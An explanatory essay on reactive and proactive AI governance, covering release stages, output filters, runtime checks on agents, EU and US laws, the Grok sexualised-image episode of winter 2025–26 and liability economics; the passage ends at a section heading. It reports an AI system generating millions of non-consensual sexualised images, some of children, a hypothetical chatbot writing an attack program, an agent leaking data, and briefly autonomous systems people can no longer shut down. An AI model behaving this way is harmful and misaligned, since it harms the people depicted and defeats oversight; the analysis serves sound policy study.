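# Reactive and Proactive AI Governance: Accountability, Explanation and the Decision to Release

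## What counts as acting before or after harm

AI governance is the set of laws, technical standards, company policies and engineering controls that shape how people build, release and use artificial intelligence. Much of it is reactive, which means it takes effect after a system has produced an output or after the output has done harm. For example, a court awards damages, a regulator collects a report, or an engineer reconstructs why a model gave the answer it did. Proactive governance takes effect before an output or a model reaches anyone who could be harmed by it or misuse it. An output is anything an AI system produces, whether text, an image, computer code, a design, a scientific finding or an action such as sending an email.

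Critics of the reactive approach say it comes too late for outputs whose harm is fast or permanent, and that somebody should decide in advance which outputs may be released. Judging that criticism requires knowing which event "too late" is measured from, and writers on the subject do not all use the same one.

Lawyers and economists say "ex ante" for before and "ex post" for after. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), a work of legal scholarship, treats "proactive" and "ex ante" as the same thing and contrasts both with litigation. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, defines ex post regulation as governing outcomes that occur once the regulated activity has begun, such as a drug company's liability for injuries after its drug goes on sale. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, draws the line at the harm instead.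 A content filter inside a chatbot already on the market acts after the activity has begun but before any harm, so it is ex post by AI Now's definition and ex ante by the primer's. It is more useful to define ex ante as before the harmful event and ex post as after it, since harm is what people want to avoid.

### From training to redress

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a program that breaks into a hospital's booking system, and the chatbot provides it. The case has nine stages, from building the model to holding those responsible to account.

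| Stage | What happens | Instruments that act around this point |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A developer fits a model to data | Removing dangerous material from the data |
| Model release | The developer opens the model to outsiders, through an online service or as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Licences and pre-release testing, both just before |
| Request | The user asks for the program | Identity checks on customers |
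| Generation | The model writes the program | Training the model to refuse |
| Output release | The service delivers the program to the user | Output filters, just before; takedown, after publication |
| Use | The user runs it against the hospital | The hospital's own security |
| Harm | The booking system fails and patients miss treatment | Backups and emergency plans |
| Detection | Somebody notices and traces the cause | Monitoring and incident reports |
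| Redress | Victims seek compensation and the responsible parties face consequences | Lawsuits and fines |

Output release also covers publishing an output or, if the output is an action, carrying it out. A hazardous output is one that could cause or enable serious harm if it reached the wrong person or somebody acted on it.

Accountability comes mostly at the end of this timeline. It is a relation in which an actor must answer for its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. An explanation is an account, given to a person, of why a system produced a particular output, so it can be given only after the output exists. Oversight means people or automated monitors watching a system with some power to intervene, and it can happen at almost any stage.

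A release mechanism holds back an output or a model until a stated condition is met, and it specifies who decides. It can hold back something harmless, which is a false positive, or let something hazardous through, which is a false negative. A government order or licence requirement that stops expression before publication is a prior restraint, a term with a long legal history. Much of the argument about release concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

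A lot of existing regulation applies after a model is released. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) describes three prominent examples. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them on the market and report serious incidents. The risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST calls for continuous monitoring and, where necessary, controlled decommissioning. The EU's data protection regulation requires notice of data breaches. It also requires organisations to complete an impact assessment before they begin high-risk processing, so even rules labelled "post-deployment" include some work done in advance.

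Harm unfolds over time, so a measure can come partway through it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) uses a shorter chain of development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact, and keeps the last two separate. In the hospital case, the break-in is the initial harm and the missed treatments are the impact. A hospital that switches to paper records within the hour has acted after the break-in but before most of the impact. The paper recommends choosing one specific use, harm or impact before looking for ways to intervene. It is also useful to do this before calling a measure late.

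### After one event, before another

Safety engineers use bow-tie diagrams, which place one unwanted event in the middle. The causes go on the left, with the barriers that should keep them from bringing about the event. The consequences go on the right, with the barriers that should limit the damage. Whether a safeguard counts as preventive or reactive depends on which event the analyst puts in the middle.

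*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the central event is an AI system providing information on how to create dangerous bioweapons. It classes training data filtering and red teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses, as preventive barriers. It classes customer identity checks and output censoring as reactive barriers. The reactive label is odd for an output filter, because a filter that catches the text before delivery stops the system from providing it to anyone. The label fits only if "providing" means generating. If the central event were instead the attacker receiving the text, the same filter would be preventive.

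Analysts can also join these diagrams end to end. *ReSonAte* (2021), a paper on assessing the risks of autonomous systems while they run, describes chains in which a consequence in one diagram is the threat or central event in the next. Most safeguards in such a chain come after one event and before another.

An output filter therefore meets the definitions of both reactive and proactive governance, because it acts after the model produces an output but before that output reaches anyone. The two labels are compatible because they refer to different events. The filter is reactive to generation and proactive with respect to release, so acting after generation is not necessarily too late. The time available for filtering varies by product. A chatbot that displays each word as it generates it leaves almost none, while a service that checks its finished answer before displaying it has as long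 as its users are willing to wait.

Some checks on AI agents, systems that carry out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions, can only happen while the agent is running. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a company database and then emails somebody outside. Either step alone is harmless, but together they may leak data. The paper proposes a policy function that takes the agent's identity, its steps so far, its proposed next action and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the action would break a rule. The check runs after the model generates the proposal and before any software executes it. A designer could not run it in advance, because the agent chooses its steps as it goes and may choose different ones next time. The framework is conceptual and the paper reports no experiments,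 so it leaves open how well anyone could estimate that probability, but the check would have to happen at this point however accurate the estimate was.

### Hazard, harm and the two releases

A hazard is a capacity to do harm, and harm is the bad outcome once it has happened. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to AI models in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. For example, a model's skill at finding software flaws is a source of risk rather than a risk itself, because risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Estimating the risk also requires knowing who would misuse the skill, against whom, and by what route. They find that published risk estimates for AI largely stop at capability scores. These scores measure only the hazard, so anyone using them to make a decision before release still has to work out how the hazard could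 lead to harm.

Sources define "AI incident" differently, which affects what a reporting law would cover. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights. It defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so a system's lasting capacity to cause harm is not itself a hazard. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts near misses as incidents, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. If a firm stopped an agent seconds before it wiped a customer's records, a law requiring companies to report "incidents" would cover the event under Wei and Heim's definition but not under the OECD's, which would class it as a hazard.

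Model release is also distinct from output release, because the first can determine who controls the second. While a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can inspect each output before delivery, change the filter or switch the model off. Once the weights are public, anyone who downloads them can run the model and decide which outputs to release. Gipiškis and colleagues list as a source of risk that a developer cannot decommission a model after someone has published or stolen its weights. Deciding to publish weights therefore also means giving up the ability to check outputs produced on other people's machines before they are released.

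### Cases that strain the definitions

Curl and Rozenshtein sort policies by whether they aim to prevent harm or respond to it. Licensing, required testing before deployment and restrictions on capabilities are "more preventive"; incident reporting and takedown duties are more responsive. They prefer prevention where harm is hard to reverse (voters cannot recast their ballots after a deceptive campaign) or arrives quickly, as in an attack on critical infrastructure. But prevention requires someone to predict the harm, and for a technology with so many uses the resulting rule may be too broad. Responsive policies let a society learn from what went wrong, but only after people have been harmed. They add that the cost of preventive rules falls first on developers, who tend to pass it on to consumers, while under a responsive regime victims bear the loss and then have to pursue compensation,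 which is easier for those with lawyers. They expect a workable regime to need both approaches.

Liability falls on both sides of the division between acting before and after harm. A court orders payment after an injury, but the prospect of paying may change what a company does beforehand. The tidiest way to classify liability is by what triggers it. A claim for damages can't begin until someone has been harmed, so liability operates ex post, and any deterrence comes from the effect of its threat on earlier conduct. Calling liability preventive without further evidence assumes that the threat works.

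Whether an incident report comes before or after harm depends on whose harm is meant. If a hospital reports how an intruder got into its systems, the report does nothing for patients who have already missed treatment, but a second hospital that reads it in time can fix the same weakness. Wei and Heim list preventing recurrence and revealing new risks among the uses of such reports. A near-miss report can come before anyone has been harmed.

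A recall can come after a model's release but before any known harm. In June 2026, for example, the US government made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its model Claude Fable 5 over potential misuse (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Harm is detected after it occurs, sometimes months later, so the absence of a reported victim on the day of a recall is weak evidence that there is none.

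A model that answers millions of requests goes through the stages from request to redress many times, so repairing a filter after it fails is too late for one run but in time for the next. Fable 5 itself returned with new guardrails, according to Harvey (2026) in *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It*. A repair does not retrieve text that already got out, and it helps little if a single copy of that text was enough to do the damage or if the next attacker tries something the engineers have not seen.

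### Collingridge's dilemma

The tension between acting early and acting on good information is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the standard account of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know that it has or will have them and are able to change the technology. These two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his summary, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive.

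Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen leaded petrol or smog. By the time everybody could see the smog, too many other things depended on the car. Collingridge called the first problem the prediction horn of the dilemma and the second the control horn. He thought trying to improve forecasting was futile and recommended "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with his remedies, which also included keeping several technical options open and making systems less sensitive to error.

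Croy identifies a problem with the recommendation. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires some ability to predict, which Collingridge had ruled out. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have worked out how much it was worth spending to monitor it. Croy's answer is that ignorance comes in degrees, and that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct.

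Past technologies have been easier to control than the starkest form of the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that new machines often cause harm in familiar ways. A novel engine, for example, still emits pollutants whose chemistry regulators understand. Failures in aviation and nuclear power are less predictable, but the danger is concentrated in standard designs or a few sites under competent operators, who can build in several layers of protection. The article finds control harder where the risk comes from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". General-purpose AI fits that description well, although some of its hazards, such as help with a known type of cyberattack, cause harm in ways defenders already understand.

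Collingridge's dilemma concerns whole technologies over decades, but releasing a single model raises a smaller version of it. Before model release, the developer has full control but knows little about what users will do, and it learns more after the weights are public, when it no longer has control. Staged release, in which a developer first offers a hosted model to a small group and widens access later, is a corrigible decision in Collingridge's sense. The period between generation and output release is more favourable still, because a reviewer can read the output before anyone outside has it. However, the reviewer cannot tell from the output what the recipient intends to do with it.

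## The argument that after-the-fact governance comes too late

Critics of reactive governance mostly argue that AI systems act and change faster than the institutions that respond to them. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) argues that laws and corporate compliance programmes fail because they depend on lawsuits, apologies, emergency patches and drawn-out legislative negotiations. It proposes a gate that halts deployment whenever a system breaches a critical safety condition, and that engineers cannot overrule. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) argues more moderately that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early, and that developers should have to deal with the risks of next-generation systems before taking dangerous steps. It also calls for liability and incident reporting, so it supports prevention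 in addition to accountability.

Neither paper sets the argument out step by step, but it needs four premises:

1. Most AI governance takes effect after an output exists.
2. Some outputs do their harm, or make it irreversible, before those measures act.
3. Later consequences, explanations and reviews do not reliably stop such outputs.
4. A check before release could stop enough of them at acceptable cost.

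If all four premises are true, somebody should run such a check. If the first is false, preventive rules already exist, and the real complaint may be that nobody enforces them. The second is only about some outputs, so one good example is enough to prove it, but it is more useful to know which outputs it covers. The third matters because a credible threat of punishment might deter people from producing the output. The fourth could be false even if the other three are true, because a real problem may have no affordable fix. This section tests the first two premises, and the rest of the text tests the other two.

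### Which laws wait for an output

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to complete a conformity assessment before putting them on the market. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy and a way for people to oversee it in use. Providers do the check themselves for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and only biometric systems on that list can currently need an outside assessor.

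No provider has to do this yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Legislators postponed the main start date, originally 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

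The assessment will also not cover many systems already on sale. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the start date can keep selling the same model without an assessment as long as the design stays the same. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

American states have relied more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and limit severe risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York's law will require a similar framework from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster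 (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US federal law of 2025, applies at a later stage than any of these. Since May 2026 it has required online platforms to remove a non-consensual intimate image, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a request from the person shown.

The table adds a new EU ban on "nudification" systems, which generate sexual images of real people without their consent.

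| Law | What it requires | When it acts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Conformity assessment | Before the system goes on the market | Starts December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, nudification ban | Adequate safeguards against generating such images or child abuse material | Before the system goes on the market, with a duty to correct later misuse | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
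| California SB 53 | Safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | Framework in advance, reports after an incident | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Framework in advance, reports after an incident | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audits | Every year, before some releases and after others | Law starts in January 2027, audits in 2028 |
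| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Removal within 48 hours of a request | After publication | In force |

The first premise is wrong as a description of what legislators have written. Of the six laws in the table, only the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty is purely reactive. The sample is small, and it leaves out ordinary liability law, which also covers AI and applies after harm occurs, but the preventive rules are too prominent to treat as exceptions.

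The premise is closer to the truth about what can stop a release today. A safety framework makes a developer plan ahead, but the developer does not need California's approval for the plan or the model. A failed conformity assessment could keep a system off the market, but the duty to carry one out has not yet taken effect. Of the laws in the table, only the nudification ban can stop a release today. It took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers a narrow class of images. China's registration of AI services and US pre-release review also come before release. No law in the table requires anyone to check each output before delivery, although the EU lists output filters among the safeguards that can be used to comply with the nudification ban.

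Writers label even the same law differently. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes the first wave of AI policy as focused on the stage before deployment, citing the AI Act, the UK's AI Safety Institute and a US executive order that President Trump has since revoked. The essay argues that testing before deployment is itself too late, because by then a dangerous model exists and somebody could steal it. *Generative AI as Digital Media* describes the AI Act's approach as "reactive risk mitigation", because it deals with measurable risks but not with what kind of public sphere AI should help create. The AI Act looks late from both positions, since the first wants governments to act before anyone builds the model and the second wants them to act before AI reshapes public debate.

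### The pacing problem

Law tends to change more slowly than the technology it governs, a gap scholars call the pacing problem. Amin and colleagues picture technical capability growing exponentially while oversight grows linearly. By the time anybody formally identifies a fault, they argue, developers have replaced the model several times. These growth rates are conceptual, not measured. Their review of 130 studies covers guardrails, developer behaviour and audit tools, so it offers little evidence on whether one legal regime works better than another.

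The AI Act is a better example. Its list of prohibited practices began to apply in February 2025. The European Commission later reviewed the list and found that it did not cover systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, a Portuguese government summary. Such tools were already in use by 2023, when a single forum for fake images of real people hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak. EU negotiators agreed on a ban in May 2026, and it applied from December.

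This example counts against preventive law at least as much as against reactive law. A ban has to describe in advance what it forbids, so a new misuse can fall outside it, whereas a general duty to pay for harm doesn't have to list every misuse it covers. The postponed conformity assessments had a similar problem, because checking a product before sale requires standards, and the standards were late. The pacing problem is a reason to worry about slow institutions, whether they act before or after harm occurs.

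Bengio and colleagues suggest writing rules early that take effect automatically when AI reaches set capability milestones and relax if progress slows. This would remove the wait for legislation, but somebody would still have to notice that a model had reached a milestone. That is again the prediction problem in Collingridge's dilemma, the difficulty of foreseeing a technology's effects early in its development. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that current tests can demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, and that developers often discover capabilities only after deployment.

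### How much harm a late response can prevent

Whether a response comes in time depends on how fast the harm builds up and how long the response takes. Suppose an output will do a total amount of harm H if nobody intervenes. Suppose also that half of whatever harm is still to come happens in each period of length h, the half-life. After time t, the harm already done is H × (1 − 2^(−t/h)). If a response takes effect at time T and stops everything from then on, the share of the total that it prevents is

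2^(−T/h).

If the half-life is 6 hours, a response that takes 48 hours comes after eight half-lives, when only about 0.4% of the harm is still preventable. If the half-life is 60 days, the same response can still prevent about 98%. The table repeats the calculation for several response times. The half-lives are illustrative.

| Response time | Half-life 6 hours | Half-life 2 days | Half-life 60 days |
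|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 48 hours (TAKE IT DOWN removal) | 0.4% | 50% | 98% |
| 72 hours (RAISE Act report) | 0.02% | 35% | 97% |
| 15 days (SB 53 report) | effectively none | 0.6% | 84% |
| 120 days | effectively none | effectively none | 25% |

The last row shows roughly how long the EU's AI Office, the Commission body that enforces parts of the AI Act, has to tell national authorities whether it will take up a case they have referred. The Office does not have to fix the problem within that time.

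Two assumptions make the figures for the statutes generous. The first is that deadlines run from the start of the harm, but a removal deadline runs from the victim's request and a reporting deadline from the developer's discovery of the incident. If a woman takes three days to find a fake image of herself and request its removal, a 48-hour deadline gives a total response time of five days. With a half-life of two days, the preventable share falls from 50% to about 18%. The second assumption is that a report is itself a remedy, but the regulator still has to act on it. However, the figures also assume that companies take all the time they are allowed, and a company can act sooner.

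The formula also shows how quickly a response must arrive to prevent a given share of the harm. Preventing half the harm requires a response within one half-life, and preventing 90% requires one within about 15% of a half-life. That is 55 minutes if the half-life is 6 hours, and nine days if it is 60 days. Automated systems can meet the 55-minute deadline, and a competent regulator might meet the nine-day one.

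Real harm may not decline at a single rate. Suppose 80% of the harm from a fake intimate image comes from the first burst of attention, with a half-life of 6 hours, and 20% comes from the image staying in search results, with a half-life of 60 days. Removing the image after 48 hours would then prevent about 20% of the total harm, almost all of it from the slow part. So a takedown duty can be far too slow to prevent most of the harm and still be worth having.

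The second premise also covers harm that becomes irreversible before it happens. Instructions for making a weapon might spread within an hour and lead to an attack a year later. Deleting the original after a day might do nothing to stop the attack. For outputs like this, the half-life should measure how fast people lose the ability to prevent the harm by withdrawing the output. Police work or physical security could still prevent the attack after that ability is lost.

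Copying alone does not make harm irreversible, however. Amin and colleagues cite leaked access credentials at the model-sharing site Hugging Face as a case where late measures fail, because revoking a credential does not recover the stolen copy. But revocation makes that copy useless, which prevents any harm the thief has not yet done. Their other example, unmonitored copies of a model, supports the premise much better, since the developer cannot switch those off.

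### The Grok images of winter 2025–26

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on Musk's social network X. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering photographs of real people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users asked the account to undress women and children or put them in bikinis, and the account posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

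In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The counts came from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

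The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit group, made a separate estimate from a random sample of 20,000 images. AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH applied that percentage to the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made over 11 days, which gave about 3 million sexualised images. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. Because this count is small, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty.

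CCDH's total is larger partly because it includes men and children. CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised and did not assess whether they had consented to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. The 3 million therefore measures the volume of images, not the number of victims or illegal images. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) sampled another 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. The dates and definitions differ, but all three studies found sexualised or scantily dressed people in about half of Grok's images.

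| Date | Event | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X launches the editing feature | 0 |
| 31 December | Copyleaks, an AI detection company, finds about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute | 2 |
| 5 January 2026 | AI Forensics publishes its study | 7 |
| 8 or 9 January | X limits Grok's image generation to paying users | 10 or 11 |
| About 12 January | Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opens an investigation | 14 |
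| 14 January | X adds blocks on undressing real people | 16 |
| 7 May | EU negotiators agree to ban nudification systems | 129 |
| 2 December | The EU ban applies | 338 |

Outsiders noticed the problem almost immediately but underestimated its size. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports Copyleaks's figure, which was a conservative count from the images Copyleaks was watching. The Times estimate is equivalent to nearly 140 sexualised images of women a minute over the nine days. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) came out at least three days before X's first restriction.

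X's restrictions worked in part. Conger and colleagues found that limiting the feature to paying users significantly reduced the number of images. After the second round of restrictions, Grok's account largely ignored requests to show people in bikinis, but it still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Users could also still make sexual images in private on Grok's own app and website.

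Regulators opened cases quickly but took much longer to resolve them. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October 2026, nine months after opening it. Some countries moved faster by blocking Grok. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) mentions Malaysia and reports that some bans ended after new safety measures. In January, the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty did not yet apply to platforms, so nobody could use it to make X take down an image within 48 hours.

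The new EU ban is a preventive rule with some reactive parts. It forbids providers from marketing systems designed to make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It also covers any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce such content, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Providers must then correct misuse that people observe or report.

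For adults, however, the ban covers only realistic images that show exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Putting a stranger in a bikini, one of the requests that made Grok notorious, seems to fall outside it. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in the EU a day after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026), though one day is too short a time to judge a law. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that the Commission was also asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

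### Slow harm, slow law and slow decisions

For many of the people in the pictures, the harm came before any regulator could have acted. Grok's account posted its images publicly, so nobody had time to object between an image's release and its publication. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, its image stayed available to anyone with the direct link. This is good evidence that the second premise holds for at least one kind of output.

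The three studies counted images. They did not track how many people saw each one over time or how badly it affected the person shown, so nobody can use them to calculate a half-life for the harm or how much of it a takedown after 48 hours would have prevented.

The formula also describes a single output, but Grok was producing them continuously. Stopping production on day ten did nothing for people whose images were already public, but it protected people whom users had not yet targeted. At the average rate in the Times estimate, each day of delay meant about 200,000 more sexualised images of women. If X had imposed its first restriction when AI Forensics published, and that restriction had stopped production completely, there would have been about 600,000 fewer.

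The episode also does not show that reacting had to take ten days. X ran the service, outsiders had evidence within two days, and X could restrict the feature without a new law or a court order. The delay before 8 January was mostly the time X took to decide to act, and a company that is slow to switch off a popular feature may also be slow to hold one back before launch. Whether the law could have forced an earlier decision is a question about enforcement.

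The EU already had a preventive rule that seems to apply. The Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess the serious risks their services create, including before they launch features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that this framework should have helped prevent the scandal, and asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or should enforce what it has. The Commission has been investigating. Because this rule already existed, Grok is an awkward example for anyone who blames the harm on a lack of preventive rules. The misuse was also easy to foresee, since people had been using other tools to make such images for years.

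The case provides little evidence about the extreme risks that most concern Bengio and colleagues, such as an autonomous system that people can no longer shut down. If that happened, later measures would by definition fail, so the second premise would be true. But their evidence that it could happen comes from arguments about how AI systems learn goals and from the history of computer worms, and no past incident provides a half-life for the formula.

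## Accountability: what liability and sanctions can prevent

The critics' third premise is that later consequences, explanations and reviews do not reliably stop hazardous outputs. This is hardest to defend for consequences, because companies that expect to be sued may take more care and so prevent accidents, even if lawsuits come years after the harm. Whether companies take more care depends on how much they expect to lose compared with what safety would cost.

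### What accountability consists of

The definition of accountability given earlier is close to that of Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he calls the body that judges the actor a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions. The forum doesn't have to impose consequences, but they must be possible, or the actor is only giving out information. A developer that posts a safety report on its website is being transparent, but it is accountable only if somebody can question the report and penalize the developer for a bad answer.

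Suppose the hospital in the earlier example, whose booking system an attacker broke into, sues the developer of the chatbot that wrote the program. The developer is the actor and the court is the forum. The developer has to give an account of how it tested the model and what filters it used, and a judge or jury decides whether that was good enough. The consequence may be an order to pay, but by then the patients have already missed their treatment.

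Such a lawsuit can compensate the victims, establish who was to blame, and deter other developers from being careless. Compensation and blame matter a great deal to the victims, but only deterrence can prevent the harm in the first place. A court can also order a company to stop what it is doing, which protects later victims but not the ones in the case. Bovens calls accountability retrospective by nature, but adds that many actors anticipate a bad verdict and change their policies to avoid it.

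### When a company finds safety worth paying for

The economist Steven Shavell has worked out when the threat of paying damages leads to enough care. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, begins with a company that can spend an amount x on precautions. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The best choice for society is the x that minimises the total expected cost:

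x + p(x)h

Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. It therefore bears all of this cost and chooses the same x that society would. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less than reasonable care. If courts set the standard of care correctly, the company meets it, because that is cheaper than risking damages. In theory, either rule leads the company to take the right precautions without anyone inspecting it in advance.

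This result fails if the company cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a precaution costs $30 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It reduces the expected harm by 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million, so it is worth its cost to society. But if the company has only $1 billion to lose, the precaution reduces its expected loss by 0.5% of $1 billion, or $5 million. The company therefore skips the precaution and is $25 million better off on average. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

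The firm may also escape paying because victims never sue, or sue and lose. The table shows what the same $30 million precaution is worth to firms of different sizes under strict liability.

| What the firm has to lose | If it is certain to pay after a disaster | If it has a 50% chance of paying |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| $6 billion | $30 million | $15 million |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $25 million |

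The firm with $10 billion could pay for the entire disaster, but it still skips the precaution if it expects to escape liability half the time.

The largest AI developers could survive a $10 billion judgment. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earns more than that in a typical quarter. But even a company of that size probably could not pay the full damages for a much larger disaster, such as a pandemic caused by an engineered virus. Far smaller damages would exceed what a start-up, or a small team that publishes a model's weights, could pay.

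A negligence rule works better when firms cannot pay in full. A careful firm owes nothing, so taking the precaution removes its entire 1% risk of having to pay, instead of only half of it as under strict liability. The precaution is therefore worthwhile for a firm with $3 billion to lose, whereas strict liability would require $6 billion. Shavell concludes more generally that a negligence rule still leads firms to take proper care unless their assets fall well short of the harm.

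However, victims also have to prove that the missing precaution caused their loss, and civil courts usually require them to show that this is more likely than not. In the example, half the disasters would have happened even with the precaution, so the chance that its absence caused the loss is exactly 50%, just short of what the victims need. A court that applied the test strictly would not hold the firm liable, even though the precaution was clearly worth taking.

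### Liability compared with safety rules

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party causing the harm could pay for it, whether anybody would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which makes sense if the company understands the risk better than a regulator. AI developers usually understand it better because they have the model, the training data and the test results. But governments may know more about some dangers, such as which biological information would help someone make a weapon.

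Liability also tends to cost less to run than regulation, because courts look only at cases in which somebody claims to have been harmed, whereas inspectors must also check companies that would never have harmed anyone. Shavell (2012) showed in a simplified model that this makes a negligence rule cheaper to enforce than regulation. With fewer cases to examine, courts can also afford to look at each company's behaviour in more detail.

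Individual lawsuits are expensive, though. Ball (2025) reports in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that victims who sue under American tort law, which covers wrongfully caused injuries and losses, receive only about half of the money awarded, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs. Victims receive about 85% under the federal vaccine injury scheme, which avoids ordinary lawsuits.

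The other two considerations, ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit, depend on the harm. Liability works well when a company's chatbot gives a customer bad advice about a refund, because the customer knows whom to blame and the company can easily pay. But if an attacker uses a model to help kill thousands of people, the damages may exceed everything the developer owns, and investigators may never learn which model the attacker used. Under Shavell's framework, rules that apply in advance are better suited to that kind of harm.

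Shavell thought governments were broadly right to leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly. His companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), found that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better on its own. Regulators lack information, and firms that might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay damages have too little reason to be careful, so using both is generally better than using either alone.

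### Many hands and a malicious user

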